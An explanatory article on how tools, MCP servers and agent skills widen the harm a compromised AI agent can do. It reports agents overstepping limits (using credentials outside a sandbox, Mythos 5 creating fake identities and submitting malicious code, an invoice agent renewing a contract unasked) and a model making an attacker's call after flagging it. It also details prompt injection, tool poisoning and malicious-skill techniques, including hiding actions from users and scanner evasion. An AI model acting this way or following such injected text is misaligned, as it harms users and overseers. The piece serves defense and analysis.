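# How skills, tools and data access widen the harm a compromised AI agent can do, and what limits it

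## What an agent is given, and what "blast radius" means

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by choosing and calling tools over several steps. While a chatbot only writes a reply, an agent handling a refund request can also read the customer's email, look up the order and issue the refund. Companies use agents for customer support, invoices, software repairs and internal research. For each of these jobs, someone has to connect the agent to real systems, such as a mailbox, a database, a payment service or a computer on which it can run programs.

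An attacker can also use those connections. An agent is compromised when an attacker's influence leads it to choose actions outside its user's task, and it acts with whatever access its owner set up. Security engineers call the harm it can still do despite the controls in place its "blast radius". Compromise is a separate event from the harm that may follow. If two companies run the same model and receive the same malicious email, one may lose a draft reply and the other its customer database, because they connected their agents to different things.

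### The parts of an agent

The model at the center takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or send a message by itself. For that it needs a harness, the software that connects it to its instructions, tools, memory and the machine on which its actions run. The harness may run on an employee's laptop or on a provider's servers. According to OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security chiefs, a harness provides no isolation of its own. The environment around it has to isolate the agent.

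A tool is a function the agent can call to read or change something outside the model, such as one that searches the ticket system or issues a refund. Agents now use many tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 kinds of threat to the protocol, describes a host application, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor, that runs a separate client for each MCP server it connects to. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to the agent, and it can run on the same laptop as the host or as a remote service on the internet.

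A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to do a kind of task, such as handling returns the way a particular company does. A tool adds something the agent can do, while a skill mostly changes how the agent works, though its scripts can also add abilities. People install skills and MCP servers from registries, which are public sites or indexes, much as programmers install software packages.

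An agent also gets access through credentials, data permissions and memory. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that open other systems. Data permissions determine which records, folders and mailboxes the agent can read with those credentials. Memory is whatever the harness saves from one session and gives the model in a later one, so a sentence that an attacker gets into memory can remain there after the original conversation ends.

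### One tool call, from request to effect

Suppose a clerk asks an agent for the status of an order. The MCP server for the order system has already registered its tools with the client, giving each a name, a plain-language description and a schema of its inputs. The harness combines these descriptions with the operator's instructions, any loaded skill, the saved memory and the clerk's question into one text, which it passes to the model. The model responds with a short structured request that names a tool and includes an order number.

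So far the model has only written a request. The harness reads the request, perhaps checks it against a policy or asks a person to confirm it, and hands it to the server. In a typical setup, the server then attaches a credential and calls the order database. The database checks the credential, finds it valid and returns the row. The harness appends the row to the text, and the model continues from there.

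An agent's request is only a written proposal until the server attaches the credential that gives it authority. An ordinary credential shows which account is calling, but not whether the clerk wanted this lookup or a line in somebody's email prompted it. OpenAI tells companies that a tool connection is not permission to use every capability the tool exposes. That is good advice, but the connection doesn't enforce it, so another component must.

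Outside text enters a step later, with the tool's result. A language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. In a well-built database interface, commands and values travel separately, so a customer's surname that happens to spell a command does no damage. The harness marks which text came from the operator, the user or a tool, and developers train models to give the operator and the user more weight, but this priority is a learned tendency and can fail. Shen and colleagues write that the protocol enforces no boundary between instructions and data, and that the model cannot reliably tell retrieved data from commands. Tool choice has the same weakness, because the model picks a tool based on a free-text description that the protocol does not validate.

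A rule against following any instructions in documents would not help much, because useful agents follow some of them, such as the setup guide in a code repository or the return policy on an internal page. The model has to judge which instructions belong to its task, and an attacker writes text to make it judge wrongly.

### Three ways to turn an agent

One way is hostile content. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the names agent hijacking and indirect prompt injection for attacks that insert malicious instructions into data an agent may take in, such as emails, websites and code repositories. Shen and colleagues recount a case from early 2025 in which attackers contributed malicious files to public repositories on GitHub, the code-hosting site. When a developer's assistant read such a file through its GitHub tool, the file redirected it to a second tool, which took sensitive data out of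 the developer's private repositories. The assistant had access to those repositories, though the attackers did not. A conventional sandbox (an environment that restricts the files, processes and network a program can reach) made no difference, because the assistant was the privileged program.

An attacker can also compromise an agent through a hostile skill or tool. The owner installs the attacker's text, which then reaches the model from a more trusted position than a stranger's email would. Shen and colleagues note that a model selecting tools treats text in a tool's name, description or input schema as system-level instruction. Most monitoring systems don't capture the description. A server can also change its behavior after a reviewer has approved it.

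Hostile code running on the agent's machine doesn't need to persuade the model of anything, so a model that resisted every injected instruction would be no safer against it. A flaw in mcp-remote, a package that connects clients to distant MCP servers, let a malicious server run commands on the computer that connected to it. Shen and colleagues put the number of affected developer environments in the hundreds of thousands. Code that runs under the agent's account can read the key files the agent can read, and may also be able to rewrite the agent's memory and instructions. Hostile content can also lead an agent to install a hostile package.

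### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

All three routes are so effective because a program usually gets its permissions from the account it runs under, whatever task it is doing. These permissions are called ambient authority. An agent that a developer starts from a terminal can normally open whatever the developer can open. If that includes the payroll folder, an agent asked to fix a parser can open it too, even though nobody decided that the task required it.

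Ambient authority makes possible an old mistake called the confused deputy, in which someone tricks a program into using its authority on their behalf. For example, a shared compiler might have permission to write to a company's billing file when its users don't. If a user names that file as the place to save the compiler's output, the compiler overwrites the bills, because it has permission to write there and never checks whether the user does.

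An agent is a deputy of this kind, but far more inputs can misdirect it. A programmer can find and fix the line in the compiler that accepts a file name, whereas any text that reaches an agent's model can act as the request, and the resulting tool call usually carries no record of whose words led to it. Shen and colleagues list the confused deputy among their 38 threats and trace the entry to MCP's own security guidance, which warns that attackers can use MCP proxies to bypass a user's consent for each client.

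### How often current models follow injected instructions

The best current models follow injected instructions in a few percent of tests, and the worst follow them in most. The rate varies greatly with how many tries an attacker gets, where the agent works and what safeguards surround the model.

Gray Swan, a security company that runs its own tests on new models, offers the broadest comparison in its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Press reports from December 2026 give the results for indirect injection. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* puts the probability of compromise across 15 different attacks at 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's Claude models close behind. The figure for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds 64.7%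 for Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

AI laboratories publish their own test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 came out in July. *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, in The Decoder, reports from it that no attack succeeded across 129 browser scenarios, and that 2.0% succeeded within 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. Zero out of 129 is a strong result, but it is still compatible with a true rate of about 2% of such scenarios. Results also vary widely with the setting. According to VentureBeat's report on the Opus 4.8 card, attackers succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, and on 2.09% once Anthropic switched on its safeguards. In the browser, the rate before safeguards was about 31%. The only figure for OpenAI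 is second-hand. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), on a small trade site, reports a company figure that implies just under 3% of indirect injections succeed.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* benchmark should be read with caution because PromptArmor is a security vendor that advertises how well its attacks work. The benchmark places attacks inside long office tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio. The attacks succeeded 2.4% of the time against Gemini 4 Carbon, 4.3% against Gemini 4 Argon, 7.6% against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 10.0% against Claude Fable 5.2 and 91.4% against xAI's Grok 4.5, with a rate of 34.9% across the original 21 models. The rate for Opus 5 was also 10.0%, compared with 2.0% on the Gray Swan test. Both figures could be right, because the two tests used different attacks and tasks. An owner's own deployment will differ from both.

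Repeated attempts help an attacker, but less than they would if each attempt were independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on an older model, measured on another benchmark, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, an attacker would succeed about 38% of the time within ten attempts and more than 99% within a hundred. The outcomes of attempts on the same target therefore seem to be somewhat correlated, with some targets withstanding many attempts.

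No model has resisted every attack from people who keep trying. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a public competition that Gray Swan ran with the British and American government AI institutes and several laboratories. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 frontier models, and every model was compromised at least once. Many of those models have since been replaced, and the rates above suggest real progress, but an attacker can choose among many targets. Someone who sends fifteen different attacks to each of 100 companies, all running the best model on the Gray Swan list, should expect to compromise about two of their agents, if the laboratory rate holds in practice. The harm at those two companies depends on what their agents can reach.

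### Three measures of reach

OpenAI offers three measures of how much harm an agent could do. An agent's reachable surface is the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can send things to. Its effective blast radius is the harm still possible once the controls are enforced. Its maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome it can cause before another independent decision is required, such as a person's approval or a payment system's refusal.

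An agent can rate high on one measure and low on another. OpenAI's guide gives the example of an agent that summarizes customer cases and drafts replies. Its reachable surface is broad because it can read sensitive records and prepare messages to people outside the organization. If a person has to approve every outgoing message, the most the agent can complete through that channel is a draft. But it can still read the records, and the approval step doesn't block any other permitted path by which the data could leave. An owner who looked only at that step would underestimate the blast radius. The guide gives no unit or scale for any of the measures, so two careful teams could rate the same deployment differently. The measures work best as questions to ask about a particular design.

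None of the three mentions an attacker, and they apply even without one. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. A human clerk would recognize a new commitment and escalate it. Conventional software would stop because renewals fall outside its rules. The agent may infer that renewal helps it process invoices, and pay. The vendor and amount may be within limits, but nobody authorized the agent to sign a contract.

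*Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub during a UK AI Security Institute test in July 2026. No outsider had compromised the model, and Anthropic called its conduct severe.

Anthropic also measures this tendency directly by placing models in a deliberately weakened sandbox. It ran more than 1,800 scenarios, and most of the tasks could not be solved from inside the sandbox. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. However, Mythos 5.2 said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was in a test, which Anthropic says makes its behavior outside tests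 harder to predict. An agent has the same credentials and tools whether an attacker or its own reasoning takes it off its task.

### An invented example: the support agent

In this invented example, an online shop runs a support agent that reads incoming mail, queries a database of 50,000 customer records, sends mail from the shop's address, and runs code to build spreadsheets and check attachments. A developer has left a key to the shop's cloud account on the machine where the code runs. No step requires a person's approval. The shop had a sensible reason for granting each kind of access, except perhaps the key, which nobody thought of as giving the agent access.

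| What the shop granted | What an attacker gains from it |
|---|---|
| Reading incoming mail | A way in: anyone who knows the address can put text in front of the model, free of charge and as often as they like. Also the contents of the mailbox, including attachments, old complaints and any password-reset links that arrive there. |
| Querying 50,000 customer records | Names, addresses and order histories for every customer, because the database account does not limit a lookup to the customer who wrote in. |
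| Sending mail | A channel that carries data to any address. Also the shop's own identity: a fraudulent payment request to a customer comes from the real sender and passes the usual checks. |
| Running code | Speed and bulk. A script can go through all the records in minutes, pack them into one file and, if the network is open, send them out without using mail. |
| The cloud key beside the code | Whatever the key's account may do, which could include copying backups, deleting storage, starting machines at the shop's expense or creating new accounts. |

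This agent's reachable surface is everything in the right-hand column. With no controls in force, the effective blast radius and the maximum completed effect are just as large. One email can start a chain that ends with all the records on an attacker's server. The loss could even exceed 50,000 records, because the key gives access to backups that may hold former customers' records and other departments' files. The key also keeps working from the attacker's computer after the shop switches off the agent, until someone revokes it.

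If the shop requires a person to approve every outgoing message, the agent can only draft mail, but its code can still open its own network connection without the approver seeing it. OpenAI specifically warns about combining a command shell with unrestricted outbound network access, because the combination can bypass higher-level controls. Removing the key is easier and cuts off the cloud account, but the agent can still reach the customer records.

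Suppose the database itself lets the agent look up only the customer whose message it is handling. If the agent cannot bypass that limit, one malicious email exposes one record instead of 50,000. Halving the model's injection rate would only have halved the shop's expected loss. The shop would still need to verify who sent each email, because an attacker who can forge customers' addresses could get their records one email at a time.

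## How a malicious skill works, and how common they are

The attacker in the support-agent example had to send an email and hope that the model would follow it. With a malicious skill, the shop's own staff install the attacker's text, and the agent is supposed to follow it.

A skill is a folder whose main part is a text file named SKILL.md. This file has a short header with the skill's name and description, followed by instructions in ordinary language. The folder may also contain scripts and reference files. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and released it as an open standard that December. Several dozen products have since adopted it, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex.

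### From publication to running code

Suppose an attacker writes a skill advertised as turning order records into spreadsheets. Publishing it takes little effort. In February 2026, ClawHub, the registry for an agent called OpenClaw, required only a SKILL.md file and a GitHub account at least a week old, according to the software security company Snyk (2026). It did not require a security review or a code signature. Two other registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, crawl public GitHub repositories and index the skills they find, so nobody has to submit them.

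Earlier add-ons faced tighter limits. Li and colleagues compare skills with ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI offered until 2024. A plugin went through a mandatory review, ran on its provider's servers and could perform only the operations in a published list.

An employee at the shop finds the spreadsheet skill and installs it. That one approval can cover everything the skill does later. Li and colleagues describe a December 2025 demonstration in which researchers ran live ransomware through a doctored skill. Once the user approved it, the skill could read and write files, download code and open network connections without asking again. A skill's author can declare what the skill needs, but the standard doesn't make the declaration binding.

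When a session starts, the harness loads only the name and description of each installed skill, so that a large collection doesn't fill the model's context. The model then chooses a skill by comparing these descriptions with the user's request. An attacker can therefore make a malicious skill run more often by describing it broadly.

When a clerk asks for a spreadsheet of the week's refunds, the request matches the skill's description, and the harness gives the model the whole body of SKILL.md. These instructions have roughly the operator's authority. A model can at least try to treat the contents of an email as data, but it can't do that with SKILL.md, which consists entirely of instructions.

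The instructions may then direct the agent to run a script from the folder. On an ordinary laptop, the script runs with the user's ambient authority. On the shop's machine, it could read the forgotten cloud key. How much a script can reach depends on where it runs. Li and colleagues point out that the same SKILL.md runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's API but with full local privileges in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which has since added isolation modes. OpenClaw also runs on its owner's machine, where it can run commands, change files and use the network. According to *From Automation to Infection* (2026), a report from the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, a compromise of OpenClaw can affect basically the entire system unless the owner sandboxes it.

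### Attacks in the code and attacks in the instructions

Some malicious skills carry the attack in their scripts. Koi, a security company, audited ClawHub and found a backdoor around line 180 of a working program for searching the prediction market Polymarket (Koi, 2026). An ordinary search triggered the backdoor and gave the attacker interactive control of the computer. Another skill posed as a weather tool, read the file where OpenClaw stores its secrets and sent the contents to an outside address. These scripts closely resemble the malicious packages that attackers have planted in other software registries for years.

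Other skills carry the attack in their written instructions. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, describe an email skill that tells the agent to blind-copy an attacker on outgoing messages without asking the user or mentioning it in conversation. The agent already has permission to send mail and blind-copy recipients. A skill for the chat service Slack forbids the agent from using its tool for asking the user questions.

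The email skill works without a bug, whereas a conventional break-in usually depends on one that the developer can fix. The harness loads the skill and the model follows its instructions, both as designed, and the mail server accepts a valid credential. The attacker doesn't need to know how to program, and Liu and colleagues compare the effort to writing a phishing email. A model may still refuse, and it should treat an instruction to hide something from the user as a warning sign. But the low injection rates for the best current models come mainly from tests with hostile emails, web pages and files, and they may not apply to text that the owner has installed.

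An instruction attack can also do harm without stealing anything. Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 research team examined a ClawHub skill named money-radar that offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. The skill instructed the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's site before answering any financial question, and always to use the referral links in the list. The publisher could change the products at any time after installation. The publisher stood to earn a commission from advice that looked independent to the user.

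Many attacks combine text and code. VirusTotal analyzed a skill named Yahoo Finance that contained almost no code, and no antivirus engine flagged it. The attack was in its setup instructions, which told users they had to download and run an outside program.

### What Liu and colleagues found in 98,380 skills

A skill that reads a password may be stealing it or may just need it to log in. Liu and colleagues therefore set out to confirm malicious behavior by running suspicious skills and watching what they did. In January 2026 they collected 25,187 skills from skills.rest and 73,193 from skillsmp.com. They scanned all 98,380 for 14 suspicious patterns using text-matching rules, and also used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model to check the written instructions. This left 4,287 candidates.

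The researchers ran each candidate three to five times with different inputs, under a 60-second limit, in an isolated environment that contained fake keys. They recorded its network traffic and file access. At least one warning sign, such as sending a fake key to an outside address, appeared in 762 candidates. Two researchers then reviewed all 762 independently and counted a skill as malicious only if both judged it at least probably malicious. They confirmed 157 malicious skills, or 0.16% of the collection. Most of the other 605 were harmless tools for jobs such as security testing and managing passwords. The registries have since removed or delisted all 157.

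The researchers counted 632 "vulnerabilities" in these skills, about four per skill. Here the word means a use of an attack technique, not its usual meaning of a mistake that someone else can exploit. The most common technique was downloading and running outside code, with 159 instances, followed by manipulating the agent's behavior with 119 and collecting credentials with 112.

Liu and colleagues found 532 of the 632, or 84.2%, in SKILL.md files and only 8.5% in scripts. But by their count, only 209 of the 632, or about a third, are techniques aimed at the agent's instructions. Many of the others in SKILL.md, such as a setup command that fetches a program, attack the computer rather than try to persuade the model.

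The researchers distinguish two types of malicious skill. Of the 157 skills, 110 are "data thieves", which download and run outside code but don't try to override the agent's instructions. They typically collect passwords, keys and email addresses. Another 16 are "agent hijackers", which override the instructions without downloading code. One posed as a tool for making AI more truthful, and its author declared it mandatory and impossible to bypass. Eight skills combine both techniques, and 23 use neither.

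The two types need different limits. A hijacker can do only what the agent's tools allow, while a data thief can take whatever its script can read. Switching off the agent stops a hijacker but doesn't undo a theft, such as that of the shop's cloud key.

One actor made 85 of the 157 skills (54.1%). Each imitates a different brand, from financial services to healthcare. All contain the same 26 lines, which assure users that their credentials stay private while the skill installs a script from the attacker's server. Because so many of the skills share one template, the averages describe this actor at least as much as malicious skills in general.

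The template also makes the division between thieves and hijackers look sharper. Liu and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.11 for the two defining techniques, where 1 would mean they occur together as often as chance predicts. If none of the 85 template skills tries to override instructions, which seems likely, the published counts imply a ratio of about 0.4 to 0.5 among the other 72 skills. The techniques would still occur together less often than expected, but 72 skills are too few to rule out chance.

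### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Liu and colleagues cite a real espionage campaign by a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 as evidence that attackers already use malicious skills. They write that the group used a harmless-looking skill to install a lasting backdoor, but Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) doesn't support that claim.

According to Anthropic, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code to attack roughly 30 organizations and broke into a handful. The operators persuaded the model to help by posing as employees of legitimate security firms. They connected it through MCP servers to standard tools for testing network defenses, and it did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic doesn't mention any skills, which it introduced only after it detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. MITRE, which maintains a public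 catalogue of attacks, also describes the campaign as using Claude Code agents and MCP tools.

Even the note on GTG-1002 in Liu and colleagues' reference list mentions MCP servers instead of skills. The mistake doesn't affect their counts, which come from skills they examined themselves. But the attackers in GTG-1002 were running their own agent, so the case provides no evidence about what happens to people who install skills from a registry.

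### The campaigns on ClawHub

ClawHub, the skill registry for OpenClaw, provides much better evidence of real attacks. OpenClaw, formerly Clawdbot and then Moltbot, is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to email, calendars and messaging apps. It quickly became popular, and Snyk counted fewer than 50 new skills a day in mid-January 2026 but more than 500 a day by early February.

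Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, or 11.9%. An OpenClaw bot helped with the audit, and the researcher Oren Yomtov validated the findings. Koi attributes 335 of the malicious skills to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The attackers named the skills after things people might search for, such as wallet trackers, YouTube summarizers and automatic updaters. They also registered 29 misspellings and variants of ClawHub's name.

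The ClawHavoc skills looked professional, but each had a "prerequisites" section that required an extra program. On Windows, the program was a trojan that could record keystrokes. It came in a password-protected archive because automated scanners can't read the contents of one. On a Mac, the instructions led to Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. It collects saved passwords, browser data, keys for logging in to remote servers and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. The skill served only to deliver the program, and the attacker no longer needed the agent once it ran.

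Several security companies counted skills from this same wave. VirusTotal linked 314 malicious skills to a single publisher, and the digital fingerprints of the Windows and Mac programs it examined match those in Koi's report. Bitdefender's *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads* ties 199 skills to another account, which used a server that Koi also lists. Adding these counts would count many skills twice. The counts cover published skills, and the companies don't say how many people followed the instructions.

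By February 16, Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. The number had more than doubled, but the share had fallen to about 7.7% because the registry had grown faster. Li and colleagues give a total of at least 1,184 skills for the February campaign.

ClawHub responded by screening skills with VirusTotal and another scanner, ClawScan. Unit 42 studied the registry from February to May 2026 and found five malicious skills that the screening had not blocked, including money-radar. Two others appeared on May 17, disguised as assistants for the trading site TradingView. They used the fake prerequisite from ClawHavoc almost unchanged, with a new server and a new data-stealing program. A fourth skill delivered Atomic Stealer from the original server, which attackers were still using more than three months after its exposure. The skill's author had added 22 megabytes of filler,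 enough to exceed the size limits of many scanners.

The fifth skill, letssendit, drew agents into a financial scheme. Its instructions led them to pay cryptocurrency into the operator's wallet. When enough agents had joined, the operator bought a new token at the lowest price before giving any to the agents, and then launched it publicly. Outside buyers could mistake the agents' coordinated activity for real demand, which would let the operator sell at a profit.

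OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. The old campaign had survived the new screening in some form, while other attackers had moved on to schemes that need no malware. Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined, so we can't tell from its five cases whether malicious skills had become rarer.

### Why the published rates differ so much

Published figures for the share of skills that are malicious range from 0.16% to about 17%, and figures for "vulnerable" skills go higher. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) reports the best-known of the higher figures, that 26.1% of skills had at least one vulnerability. Some of the same researchers later worked on the 98,380-skill survey.

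The 26.1% is 8,126 of the 31,132 skills that remained after filtering. Li and colleagues mistakenly give the number collected before filtering, 42,447, as the total scanned. More importantly, the January study counts malicious code, careless code and risky patterns such as overly broad file access, and the researchers state that their method can't reliably tell these apart. Skills for security testing had the highest rate, 67.4%, partly because such tools legitimately do things that look like attacks. The study also reports that 5.2% of skills had high-severity patterns that strongly suggest malicious intent, but the researchers didn't run the skills to check.

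Snyk scanned 3,984 skills on February 5 and found some kind of security flaw in 1,467 (36.8%) and at least one critical issue in 534 (13.4%). Human reviewers confirmed malicious content in 76 (1.9%). In its headline, Snyk calls the 1,467 flawed skills "malicious payloads" and claims prompt injection in 36%, but its own table gives 2.6% for ClawHub. It also isn't entirely clear which skills the percentages cover, because Snyk attributes the 3,984 to ClawHub and another registry, skills.sh, in one place and to ClawHub alone in another.

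*ClawdPwned*, another audit of OpenClaw skills, lists 49 of 2,556 skills as likely malicious, also 1.9%. It appears on the website of the machine-learning conference ICLR.

| Source | Where and when | Skills examined | Share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, February study | skills.rest and skillsmp.com, January 2026 | 98,380 | 0.16% (157) | Malicious, confirmed by running the skill and by two reviewers |
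| Snyk | ClawHub and skills.sh, February 5 | 3,984 | 1.9% (76) | Malicious, confirmed by human review |
| *ClawdPwned* | OpenClaw skills, early 2026 | 2,556 | 1.9% (49) | Likely malicious |
| Liu and colleagues, January study | skills.rest and skillsmp.com, December 2025 | 31,132 | 5.2% | Patterns that suggest malice, found by automated scan |
| Koi | ClawHub, by February 16 | Over 10,700 | About 7.7% (824) | Malicious |
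| Koi | ClawHub, before that update | 2,857 | 11.9% (341) | Malicious, validated by a researcher |
| Snyk | ClawHub and skills.sh, February 5 | 3,984 | 13.4% (534) | At least one critical security issue |
| Bitdefender | OpenClaw skills, first week of February | Not given | About 17% | Malicious behavior |
| Liu and colleagues, January study | skills.rest and skillsmp.com, December 2025 | 31,132 | 26.1% (8,126) | Any vulnerability, including careless code |
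| Snyk | ClawHub and skills.sh, February 5 | 3,984 | 36.8% (1,467) | Any security flaw |

The two studies by Liu and colleagues show how much verification can change the estimate. Both used the same two registries, about a month apart. The first found that 5.2% of skills looked malicious, while the second confirmed only 0.16% as malicious. The collections differed considerably, since skillsmp.com had grown from about 15,000 skills to 73,000, but the stricter test probably explains much of the more than 30-fold drop.

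That test also missed some attacks, so 0.16% is a lower bound. The researchers reviewed 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed. They judged 1.9% to be real attacks that their method had missed, which suggests about 78 in the whole group. Another 93.2% contained dormant triggers, such as a delay or a check for a particular kind of computer, that the short test hadn't set off. The overall rate is probably lower than the roughly 4% it would be if all those skills were malicious, because nobody saw them do anything malicious and the same team found that most of the 605 flagged but unconfirmed skills were harmless. The test may also have missed attacks that exist purely in words, since all of its warning signs depended on something happening in the test environment.

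The rate on ClawHub depends most on when the skills were counted. Koi took its first count in the middle of the ClawHavoc campaign. Without that campaign's 335 skills, it would have found six malicious skills among 2,522, or 0.24%. Malicious skills also seemed twice as common on skillsmp.com as on skills.rest because of the one actor with 85 skills. Without those 85, the rates are 0.07% and 0.08%. Publishing another copy takes little effort, so one attacker can sharply raise the share of skills that are malicious.

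Bitdefender's 17% figure is harder to assess, because the company doesn't say how many skills it examined or how it confirmed that the ones it counted were malicious. The figure is plausible for a week when ClawHavoc was at its height, but it isn't a reliable estimate for skills in general. Bitdefender, Koi and Snyk also used their reports to promote their own skill scanners, which gives them a reason to prefer alarming numbers.

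The best-supported estimate is that at least 0.16%, and possibly a few percent, of skills on the two general registries were malicious in January 2026. On ClawHub, the share briefly reached around 12% in early February, almost entirely because of one campaign. When Liu and colleagues repeated their collection from the general registries later in 2026, they found 12.6 times as many skills.

The share of unsafe skills in a registry also differs from a user's risk of installing one, because people don't pick skills at random. Snyk warns that anyone who installed a skill in the previous month has a 13% chance of having one with a critical flaw. Yet its detectors for critical issues flagged none of the top 100 skills on skills.sh, partly because Snyk had tuned them to avoid false alarms on widely used skills. Popular skills can still be unsafe. According to Li and colleagues, a campaign in July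 2026 reached more than 1.7 million installations before anyone disrupted it, and collected server keys and cloud credentials from developers' machines.

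## How tools and MCP servers become ways in

An agent's owner can open a skill's folder and read everything in it. A tool on an MCP server is harder to inspect, because the agent works from a short description and never sees the program behind it. An attacker can put instructions in the description or hide harmful actions in the program. Attackers can also exploit an honest developer's tool if they can make it do things it wasn't meant to do.

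### What the agent sees of a tool

Suppose the shop's support agent can also track parcels through a parcel company's MCP server. As with the order lookup, the model gets the tool's name, description and input schema, and later its result. The schema can describe each input in words.

*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model chooses tools entirely from the server's own text, and that MCP has no built-in way to check whether that text is accurate. The model never sees the server's code, and if the server runs on somebody else's computer, the agent's owner usually can't see it either.

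Most descriptions also give the model little guidance on safe use. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examines 1,856 tools and finds that about 65% of descriptions state only the basic function. For example, "adds files to the repository" doesn't specify which files are off limits. Only 7.0% include any security guidance, such as a limit on what the tool should access. For individual inputs, the figure is 1.8%.

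### Descriptions that carry instructions

In tool poisoning, an attacker writes instructions for the model into a tool's description or schema. The security company Invariant Labs described the attack in April 2025 and used it to steal data through Claude Desktop and Cursor. If an attacker published the parcel tracker, they could write in its description that every lookup requires some unrelated customer data as an extra input. The model might accept this as the way the tool works, and the clerk would see only a parcel lookup.

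A poisoned tool can do harm without being called. The harness normally gives the model the descriptions of all connected tools together, so text in one description can change how the model uses another tool. *MCP-ITP* (2026) automates this version of the attack, in which the agent misuses a legitimate tool and never calls the poisoned one. The record of tool calls then lists only legitimate tools.

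*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) tested 45 attack scenarios against 18 models. Each model ran in 11 frameworks, which are software libraries for building harnesses, and once without a framework. Each agent was connected to a malicious server and a legitimate one with five working tools. Shaikh and Montaruli let the tools run and used a separate web server to record any planted secrets that reached it, whereas earlier benchmarks mostly checked whether the model requested the attacker's tool call.

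The attacks succeeded in 2,113 trials, or 22.9%. In 64.9% of these successes, the only evidence was that the agent made the call the attacker wanted. In another 23.0%, the agent also contacted the attacker's server, and in the remaining 12.1%, the server also received a planted secret. Confirmed theft therefore occurred in about 2.8% of all trials. The other calls could still do harm in a real system, for example by changing data.

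Attack success depended most on the model. Attacks succeeded 0.4% of the time against Claude Fable 5, 1.5% against Claude Opus 4.8 and 49.7% against Amazon's Nova Pro. Opus 4.8 refused 223 times while explicitly citing the poisoned description. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes wrote that it had found a prompt injection and then made the attacker's call anyway, so a warning in a model's output doesn't prove that it refused.

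Nine of the frameworks were about equally vulnerable, with attack success rates between 23% and 26%. The researchers found no deliberate defense against tool poisoning in any framework's code, but two others had lower rates because of features that weren't intended as defenses against it. Pydantic AI rejects tools with duplicate names, which reduced the rate to 16.6%, and AG2 restricts how tools are executed, which reduced it to 4.6%. The researchers sent five reports to four vendors, who rejected them all. They also tested a scanner that looks for suspicious wording in tool descriptions, which rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios and 7.2% of 125 harmless descriptions. Such a scanner can't detect an attack that arrives later in a tool's result.

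*Weighing the Envelope* (2026) summarizes MCPTox, a 2025 benchmark with 1,348 malicious cases based on 45 real servers, in which more capable models were often easier to exploit. A model that follows instructions well may also follow an attacker's. But some of the most capable models in the 2026 tests were the most resistant, which suggests that their developers have made progress. We can't measure how much by comparing the two benchmarks, because they use different attacks and definitions of success.

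Long tasks may offer some protection. *SEAL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that simple tool poisoning became much less effective over many rounds of work, but a more elaborate attack could restore its effect. It is unclear how often attackers use tool poisoning outside the laboratory. Shen and colleagues cite community reports of poisoned descriptions in two registries, Smithery and Glama, but give no count.

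### Code that does more than its description says

A model that ignores every poisoned description can still call a tool whose code is harmful. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) mentions an unofficial server for the email service Postmark that silently blind-copied every outgoing message to attackers. The tool sent the email as the agent asked, and nothing in its description or result would have shown the model that something was wrong.

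Tool descriptions often don't match the code, even without an attacker. Shi and colleagues compared the two for 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers and judged 9.93% inconsistent. Most often, the description claimed something the code couldn't do. In other cases, the code did more than the description disclosed, as in the researchers' example of a weather tool that also saves the cities a user asks about and sends them to an analytics service. The developer may consider this harmless, but the user never agreed to it.

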